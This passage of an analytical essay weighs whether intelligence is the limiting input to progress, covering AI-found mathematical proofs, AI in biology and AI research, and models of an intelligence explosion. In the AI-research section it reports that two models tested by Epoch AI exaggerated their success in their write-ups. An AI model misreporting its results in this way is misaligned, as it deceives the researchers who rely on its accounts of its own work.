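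The present kind of chip will reach its efficiency limit much sooner. Besiroglu and Erdil, who compared the intelligence explosion to a "horsepower explosion", estimated with Anson Ho in 2023 that it could become only about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was then. Further gains would require a different design. In principle, a computer that never erased information could even avoid the minimum energy per bit, because that minimum applies only to erasing. A redesign can therefore sometimes change which limit applies, although the limits themselves stay fixed.

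### Does intelligence have a ceiling of its own?

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. This efficiency has a maximum, as a guessing game shows. Suppose you have to find a whole number between one and a million by asking yes-or-no questions. The best strategy is to halve the remaining range each time, which finds the number in at most 20 questions. A poor player might need hundreds, but no level of intelligence can reliably find it in 19.

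In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet suggests that clever people are already fairly close to the optimum. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from tools like computers and notebooks.

Towell argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a notebook can store facts but doesn't let anyone think about them all at once. A person can write down 500 variables but consider only about seven together, so they may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, because a protein's shape depends on interactions among very many parts. Researchers had supercomputers for decades before AlphaFold but could not predict these shapes reliably. But AlphaFold also learned from more than a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories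 had determined experimentally, so its success doesn't show what a larger working memory could have done without that data.

Towell also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of learning beats all others on every possible problem. He concludes that human minds are close to optimal only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. The theorem does not prove this, because it averages over all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern at all. The real world has a lot of structure, and one method of learning might well be best for most of the problems in it.

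Even if Chollet is right about the optimum, it limits only how much a mind learns from each piece of evidence, not how fast the mind works or how many copies of it exist. Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed in millions of copies. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing power and algorithms keep improving for another ten years as they did over the past decade, the number of copies that can run would multiply by more than the world's population.

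A million copies could play a million guessing games at once, and finish them all in a moment if the answers came instantly. But if each of a game's 20 questions required a three-month experiment and depended on the answer before it, every game would still take five years. The copies could shorten this by testing several possible questions at the same time, but that would require extra experiments. They could instead ask about all 20 binary digits of the number at once and finish in three months, which works only because those questions don't depend on one another. Much of the value of extra intelligence in research may come from finding questions that can be answered independently.

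## What have recent AI systems shown about intelligence as the missing input?

Mathematicians can test ideas quickly because they need no mice, permits or particle accelerators, and software can check a finished proof in hours. Biologists have to wait for results from cells and patients. AI researchers are in between, because they test ideas on computers, but a large test can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If intelligence has been the missing input, AI should help most in mathematics, where the work is almost entirely thought. Its effect in the other fields should show how much they also lacked other inputs.

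### Three old problems solved in one autumn

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, describes how evenly the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) are spread among the whole numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. According to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof took about six weeks of work with the company's AI, Claude.

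The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Someone also has to confirm that the code states the Riemann Hypothesis correctly, because a valid argument can still prove the wrong theorem. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community checked both the argument and the statement within a day, using several independent checking programs. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines.

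Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the mathematician, Alpöge, started from an argument Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. It proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis in an easier setting, using a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in them.

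Anthropic had already given Claude the same problem in August, but Claude had only improved a related result. Nobody made a new measurement or built a new instrument between the two attempts. They differed in the AI, the amount of effort and Alpöge's guidance, so this is about as close as any historical case comes to adding only thought.

The second problem concerns how long some puzzles take to solve. Imagine n switches and a list of rules, each involving three of them. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that even the best method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where c is some fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026)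 gives the running time of the method with which OpenAI's AI disproved this. Leaving out a minor factor, it is

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

The O stands for an unspecified constant. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c.

OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October 2026 and the company checked it in Lean a day later, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. A model at Anthropic found its own refutation on the same day. Researchers posted simpler versions within days of the announcement, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page version that needs no advanced machinery. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, notes that they used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. So people could perhaps have found a proof years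 ago, although it is much easier to look for one once they know it exists.

The third problem is how quickly a computer can multiply two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the limit to be 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how OpenAI's AI settled the question. In October the AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, a result mathematicians have since proved in other ways, and in November it proved that no method can do better. The Lean check covers only methods that don't use division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division generally doesn't change the exponent.

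In all three cases, the missing input was intelligence. Mathematicians already had the data and equipment they needed, and the problems were resolved soon after AI systems became good enough. The two refutations on the same day resemble the simultaneous inventions that Ogburn and Thomas collected. Here, the newly available input was sufficiently capable models.

The results don't show whether the problems needed better thinking or only more of it. A million tireless but ordinary mathematicians might well solve problems that everyone before them had failed to solve. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used, and it published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October alone. We also don't know how many other famous problems the same systems tried and failed to solve.

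### Why none of the three is a technology yet

IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. One reason is that engineers never had to wait for a proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was certain to be right if a broader version of the hypothesis held. Alpöge's proof covers the broader version too, so the test is now certain to be right. But it runs no faster than before, and programmers had long used a variant that has a negligible chance of giving a wrong answer.

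The refutation of ETH provides a new algorithm, but nobody can benefit from running it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own parameters that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that it takes so long that nobody could ever use it.

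GeekWeek cites an analysis that puts the threshold at 10 million switches. Szeider's figure is better supported, because he published a program that reproduces it, but the lower figure would hardly make the method more useful. Trying every setting of 10 million switches takes up to 2^10,000,000 steps, and a method that only starts to be faster at that size takes about as long.

A better choice of parameters would not fix this, because the fraction in the exponent shrinks too slowly. If the unspecified constant were 1, the exponent would still be about half of n for a puzzle with as many switches as there are atoms in the universe. Meanwhile, ordinary software already solves many industrial puzzles with millions of switches, because real puzzles usually have regularities that the worst cases lack.

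The result on matrices partly sets a limit on improvement. For tables with 10,000 rows, the proof shows that every method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the school method needs a trillion. There may be a lot of room for improvement between these numbers, but nobody has a practical method that comes near the lower one, and Maier expects no change to everyday computing. The proof also shows that no amount of intelligence will find a method with an exponent of 2, so people don't need to search for one.

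Thought alone can produce a usable technology when the technology is software. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. One of its programs assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the company reported that this recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The gain is small, but Google could use the program without building anything. Usefulness was also part of how AlphaEvolve's answers were judged, whereas nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis as a problem for its practical value.

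The autumn's results may still become useful. In 1940 the British mathematician G. H. Hardy was pleased that number theory had no warlike purpose, but in 1977 it became the basis of a widely used method of encryption. Impagliazzo, interviewed in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), expects almost no one to be affected immediately, but points out that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. These improvements might eventually bring better tools for analysing scientific data, or force people to adopt stronger encryption.

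Human understanding may take longer than the proofs did. Fields Medalist James Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Impagliazzo says the thinking that leads to a solution is often more valuable than the solution. If he is right, and if people have to apply that thinking themselves, reading and explaining proofs could become the next bottleneck, though AI systems might do that work too.

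### Biology, where somebody has to run the experiment

Proteins fold into complicated shapes that largely determine what they do. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts most shapes in minutes or hours, and since 2022 the company has offered more than 200 million predictions for free. Protein shapes suddenly went from scarce to abundant, so we can look at what happened to the research that uses them.

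A 2025 study by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new protein structures from experiments than they otherwise would have. AlphaFold's predictions help with these experiments because X-ray measurements of a protein are hard to interpret without a rough idea of its shape. Papers linked to AlphaFold were also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

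These figures may be too high if the best laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. Even at face value, 40% is a modest gain from making one step nearly effortless. If the whole gain came from saved time, then by the reasoning of the pump workshop, prediction would have replaced about 29% of the work, since 1/(1 − 0.29) is about 1.4. The other 71% would have been tasks such as growing, purifying and measuring the protein. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that thought was one bottleneck in structural biology, but not the only one.

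Newer systems propose what to test. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) asked an AI system of the same name to find a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin read the literature, suggested helping certain cells in the retina clear away debris, and chose drugs to try. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and proposed the next experiments. Its best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months, but the evidence comes from cells in a dish. Nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients with macular degeneration, which would take years of trials.

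Google's Co-Scientist generates many hypotheses and compares them against one another. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes three tests of the system. In one, it suggested existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, some of which stopped cancer cells growing in the laboratory. In another, it proposed targets for treating liver scarring, and researchers confirmed some of them in miniature livers grown from human cells.

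The third test attracted the most attention. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria. They had not yet published the answer, which is that the DNA builds its own shell and borrows tails from different viruses. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. However, the material it received included the team's 2023 paper, which had already reported that the DNA borrows tails. The two days also can't be compared with all the years of work, because the team spent part of that time showing that the explanation was true. If an AI had offered the explanation at the start, the team would have avoided false turns but would still have had to do the decisive experiments.

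OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated the experiments too, in a project from early 2026 to lower the cost of making proteins using the extracted contents of cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, robots in Ginkgo's laboratory prepared them and measured how much protein they made, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best reduced the estimated cost by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. People still loaded the ingredients and improved the procedures.

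This result is closer to use than the others, since Ginkgo now sells the improved mixture. But its customers are mostly other laboratories, and the test involved only one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows green. The project also doesn't show how much intelligence contributed, because the 40% is relative to an earlier published recipe. To isolate GPT-5's contribution, somebody would have to give the same robots and 36,000 attempts to an ordinary optimisation program or a good biochemist. If the program did nearly as well, most of the improvement would be due to the robots.

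All of these biologists chose problems with a quick test. Cells take up debris within hours, and researchers can measure the yield of the glowing protein the same day. We can infer little from these successes about ageing or osteoporosis, where each test takes years.

### AI research and the work that agents can't yet do

AI companies have access to more AI than anyone else, and their researchers know how to use it. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan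 casi la* (2026).

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Share that agents completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

If a project needs one task from each of the first, third and last rows, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the others, an agent would complete all three unaided only about 7% of the time. People therefore still have to step into nearly every project, even though agents do most of the monitoring.

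People also supply most of the ideas. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and according to Infobae, researchers who named central ideas from its initial training credited all of them to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with an AI agent. One said the main idea was human but worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

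Progress has risen much less than activity. In October each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a capability index created by the research group Epoch AI. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024, but the two figures cover different periods and models, and the first period began well before the surge in agent use. OpenAI acknowledged in September that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures of activity.

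One of those bottlenecks is computing power. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Together, the answers suggest that losing 40% of a team's people would be about as bad as losing 30% of its computing power. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they come from people who work with colleagues, computers and coding agents every day.

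Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI writes most of its production code, the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026. The company's internal measure of capability had been rising at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, sounded more optimistic a month later, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without figures for the later period.

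Writing code may not have been what limited DeepMind's progress, just as arithmetic was not what limited science before computers. Intelligence could still be the bottleneck, because choosing what to try also takes intelligence, and people still do most of the choosing.

Epoch AI tested that kind of work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), which asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found and that the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't match the human method. They had already been exposed to it, so their scores don't show that they can invent one.

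The failure suggests that one kind of intelligence, which researchers call taste, is still scarce in AI research, not that intelligence matters little. People had found the method by thinking and experimenting. More money for experiments might have helped the models, but they most obviously lacked the ability to think of the right idea. The test can't show how scarce taste is, because there was only one method to find. The models that made the autumn's mathematical discoveries may also have been more able than the two that Epoch AI tested.

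### Science and the economy as a whole

Individual successes may be unusual, so it helps to look at science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., *Nature*, 2026) examined 41 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier.

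Yet AI research in a field covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research did, and the scientists who cited the same AI paper interacted 22% less with one another's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data. If so, the available data limits what AI can do, and scientists respond by choosing subjects where there is enough of it. They then produce more papers on familiar questions and pay less attention to questions that need new measurements.

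The threefold difference doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because ambitious scientists with large teams are probably more likely to adopt new tools, and they would have published more anyway. Papers are also a weak measure of progress, for the same reasons as patents. Most of the AI in the study was older methods for finding patterns in data, which people had to direct at every step, so the study provides little evidence about systems that can prove theorems or plan experiments.

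Productivity statistics avoid the problem of counting papers, but they react slowly. By the first official estimate, output per hour in American business grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, more than twice its long-run average. Quarterly figures vary a lot, though, and statisticians often revise them. Noah Smith looked at productivity growth in 2026 and thought it seemed much the same as before.

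Benjamin Jones's 44% speed-up would raise yearly productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points, but it might take about nine years to detect. If growth in a single year typically departs from its average by 1.2 points, an average over n years is uncertain by about 1.2/√n points. After nine years that uncertainty falls to 0.4 points, and a lasting rise twice that size would be fairly easy to distinguish from chance. A rise of 2.4 points would stand out in a single year. The lack of any obvious break in the figures therefore counts against a very large effect so far, but we can't tell from it whether there has been a modest effect or none.

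## Could superintelligence remove the bottlenecks that slow it?

So far, AI has had to work with laboratories, chips and power plants that people designed mostly without it. A superintelligence could improve them. If it designed faster experiments, better chips and robots that build factories, today's bottlenecks would be a poor guide to how fast technology might advance in twenty years.

### A century of progress in a decade

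MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological development in less than ten. Their decade begins around parity, the point where AI systems contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers do. They think parity is likely within twenty years and possible much sooner. Their argument has five steps:

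1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Each year, the same computing power can run about ten times as many equally able AI systems, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power.
3. Before parity, this makes little difference to total research effort. After parity, the total grows almost as fast as the AI part.
4. A century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers partly duplicate one another's work.
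5. Even if AI progress slows considerably, research effort will grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after parity.

The 600 comes from the idea production function, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year and becomes about 3.5 times as good in a century. For technology to improve ten times as fast, effort must first jump 21.5-fold (ten to the power 1/0.75). It must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to keep up with the growing difficulty, which is a further 29-fold increase over ten years. The total increase is about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double roughly every year.

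The ten-million-fold figure comes from their conservative scenario, which assumes that companies can no longer increase the computing power they use to train models and that AI does not set off an accelerating feedback loop in software research. Effort still grows fivefold a year, and they calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of technological progress. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

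### Testing the steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort, comparing yearly increases of 2,400% (25-fold growth) and 4%. Measured by doubling time, it grows about 80 times faster, since AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years. The 25-fold figure may also be too high. It relies partly on the falling price of using AI, which reflects cheaper chips and competition as well as better software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better software contributes about threefold growth a year. Combined with 2.5-fold growth in computing power, that gives 7.5-fold growth. The conservative scenario assumes only fivefold growth, so this correction does not undermine the argument.

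It matters more whether additional AI researchers can replace better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a standard model of AI research implies, oddly, that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that ability can beat numbers, and cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves. They infer that their own estimate is too low, because companies can also use their progress to run cleverer models. But if models stopped getting cleverer, running more copies might achieve much less than the equation implies.

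Additional researchers may also run out of useful work while they wait for experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a formula in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, an idea they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In the conservative scenario, progress then becomes 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". But progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. On average it is about seven times as fast, so the decade produces only about 70 years' worth of progress, even assuming ideas don't get harder to find. In the aggressive scenario, it would produce about 130 years' worth.

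Research also needs laboratories, instruments and people who can use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving physical inputs a weight of 30% and thinking 70%. They find that thinking then has to grow faster, but still much more slowly than they expect it to grow. But they combine the two inputs with a geometric average, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. With the harmonic average that Benjamin Jones favours (θ at −1), unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort by a factor of only 1/0.3, or 3.3, if physical inputs stayed fixed. A 600-fold rise would then require at least 180 times as many physical inputs, doubling about every 16 months for a decade.

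The first of their two main replies to worries about physical bottlenecks is that the overall pace is an average across fields. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and drug development and particle physics least. A century's worth of total progress could come from the fast fields even if the slow ones stood still. This argument works if we measure progress by adding up discoveries, but they acknowledge that it works less well for productivity, because a sector that improves quickly can shrink as a share of the economy.

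The second and stronger reply is that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing and analysing experiments, and could replace some of them with simulations. If each experiment became ten times as informative, the laboratories would need to grow 18-fold instead of 180-fold. But nobody knows how much more informative experiments can become, and the limit surely varies between fields.

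### When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI might also speed up the growth of its own inputs. Many technologies have helped to improve themselves without causing an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions that better chips run better chip-design software. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but only by saving them a little time.

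Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the difference with AI researchers that write papers about making AI more efficient. At first, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Further doublings take more papers because the easy ideas have already been found.

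| Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress continues at a constant rate |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress speeds up |

In the last row, the doubling times add up to eight months, so the equations reach infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in every row, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out acceleration.

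Cunningham and colleagues give a general condition. Suppose AI algorithms become 1% more efficient, and through some chain of effects this raises the amount of efficiency that research adds each year by 0.5%. That chain then has a strength of 0.5. To find the strength of a chain with several steps, multiply the elasticities of the steps. Then add up the strengths of all the chains:

- below 1, the growth rate falls as technology advances;
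- at exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant;
- above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

This condition applies when outside inputs, such as human staff, are fixed. If those inputs keep growing, progress can be fast in all three cases. One of the chains is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which has a strength of 1 − β. To sustain acceleration, the other chains must therefore have strengths that add up to more than β.

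### AI that improves AI software

AI could speed up its own improvement fastest through software, because that doesn't require building anything physical. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months before AI did much of the research. If AI did all of it, Forethought's rough guess is that a doubling might take a month or two at first.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself:

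1. AI algorithms and the effort that goes into improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They infer that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% better.
2. Raising AI capability by one unit on Epoch AI's index takes about 15% better algorithms.
3. Each extra unit therefore has to raise research productivity by about 15% to make up for the effort of the next one.
4. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. By then, models were about 16 units above those available when the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply productivity by four, so each unit brought about 9%.

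In this calculation, the loop reaches about 0.6 of the required strength. The figure could well be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated their gains. If AI only doubled productivity, each unit raised it by about 4%. But the gain per unit has also been rising, which the average doesn't show. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first eight units and to four times that starting level over the next eight, each recent unit raised it by 13%.

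The 15% threshold is uncertain too, because it assumes a return to research of 1, meaning that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency once. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles like 3-SAT. With a return of 1.4, the threshold would fall to 11%.

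Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers, so progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the return is 1.4 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 18% less time than the last, and the equations give infinite efficiency in under six months. If it is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that automated software research would keep accelerating at roughly even, which seems reasonable because the range for the return includes values on both sides of 1.

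Computing power is the clearest remaining limit. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work before final training runs. A million AI researchers would have to share the same computers, and training a new model can take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training, so both could keep getting faster.

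This reply may fail if better algorithms need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough chips to exploit it, and the software loop stalls. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger models. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might look for different algorithms.

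AI may also accelerate only part of the work, and the rest would limit the gain, as building time did in the pump workshop. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They think growth spurts are likely, because AI improves fastest at tasks with answers it can quickly check.

For the same reason, they separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The software loop needs only the narrow kind. An AI could become superhuman at making code run faster, and use this to improve itself further, without getting better at running a hospital or choosing a drug to test. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still lead to a broad one if, for example, the AI discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

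### Better chips and more of them

By one measure, the feedback loop is much stronger for chips than for software. Chips had a β of about 0.2 between 1971 and 2014, which means a return to research of roughly five. AI already contributes to chip design through AlphaEvolve, which has found improvements to circuits that are now in production.

But the loop is slow, because a new chip design takes months to manufacture, and a new generation of chips usually needs new equipment and often a new factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build. Genewein and colleagues add that large models spend a growing share of their time moving data between chips, so faster chips may sit idle unless the connections also improve. The high return also comes from a period when transistors could still shrink a great deal. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors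 are now only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Companies can also buy more of today's chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, mainly because companies have been spending more. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the power supply. AI could help design power plants and plan their construction, but people or machines would still have to build them.

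### Robots that build factories

Machines have always needed people to run them, so adding machines without adding workers eventually brought little benefit. If AI and robots could do all the work, twice as many factories could build twice as many new factories, giving this loop a strength of about 1 even without new inventions. Any improvement in technology would push it above 1, until natural resources ran short. This may be the best reason to take the loop seriously. Davidson and MacAskill argue in *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

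Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages: AI directs human workers, robots replace those workers, and finally very small machines build things with atomic precision. They think the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They get this by multiplying rough guesses that workers become twice as productive, organisations three times as well run, and manual workers twice as numerous. For the second stage, they estimate that robots and their factories could double about once a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry.

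MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a robot that costs $100,000 to buy and perhaps $25,000 a year to run. Because it works nearly around the clock, it does the work of five people who earn $50,000 each, so it would pay for itself in under six months. But the calculation assumes that the robot is as skilled as a person and that wages stay at $50,000 as large numbers of robots enter the workforce.

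Companies may be unable to build robots as quickly as the robots pay for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, output across all types of robot now doubles about every three years, and it can't rise far above this trend until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movements, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times the present output of humanoids, so if output doubled every year and suppliers did not expand, it would reach the limit in about five years.

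Over ten years, output grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year, but only about 10-fold if it doubles every three years. If θ is −1 and research needs 180 times as many physical inputs, only the faster growth would be enough for a century of progress in a decade. Even then, the extra laboratories would help only with experiments that can run at the same time.

Materials impose a later limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels on 2% of the oceans could raise the world's energy supply about a hundredfold. With present designs, the panels would need about 20 billion tonnes of copper, but known deposits and estimates of undiscovered ones total about 6.6 billion. The project would therefore require panels that use less copper, or better ways to mine the far larger amount found at low concentrations in the Earth's crust, and AI might help develop both.

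### Output that pays for more research

More capable AI can also raise output, which can pay for more chips, data and experiments. This loop is still weak across the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

The loop is stronger inside AI companies, where revenue has grown about threefold a year. Leading models have gained about 14 units a year on Epoch AI's index. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, each unit raised revenue by about 8%. If the companies also bought computing power in proportion to their revenue, this loop would have a strength of about 0.5. Adding the 0.6 for software would bring the total just above the threshold of 1.

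This estimate is probably too high, since some of the revenue came from customers who were just starting to use AI. The companies also rely heavily on investors, who may spend more or less than revenue justifies. No company can triple its revenue every year for long in an economy that grows by a few per cent, so the loop could continue only if it eventually made the whole economy grow faster.

### Are the growth assumptions justified?

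Thorstad objects that arguments for an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than the evidence supports. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model of world population, which fitted past growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed. Likewise, evidence that AI is improving itself quickly now would not show that it will keep doing so until its intelligence has grown a thousandfold.

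This is a strong objection to forecasts of unlimited growth. It is weaker against forecasts of a century of progress in a decade, because the conservative scenario doesn't depend on an accelerating feedback loop. But that scenario still extrapolates by assuming that AI research effort will grow fivefold a year for ten years after parity, even though many of the easiest improvements may be gone by then.

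Thorstad also argues that AI researchers would not escape diminishing returns, because the problems themselves get harder. Genewein and colleagues accept this but expect the supply of researchers to grow much faster. Sustaining Moore's law took an 18-fold increase in human researchers over four decades. A company might run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or at the same cost after little more than a year of progress. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the larger team would still have to wait for experiments.

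Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. Epoch AI's index rises similarly, by about 4.5 units each time the computing power used for training doubles. But steady gains on an index can have exponential effects. If each unit makes researchers 9% more productive, eight units double their productivity and sixteen quadruple it. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale, so measuring what they add to research is more useful.

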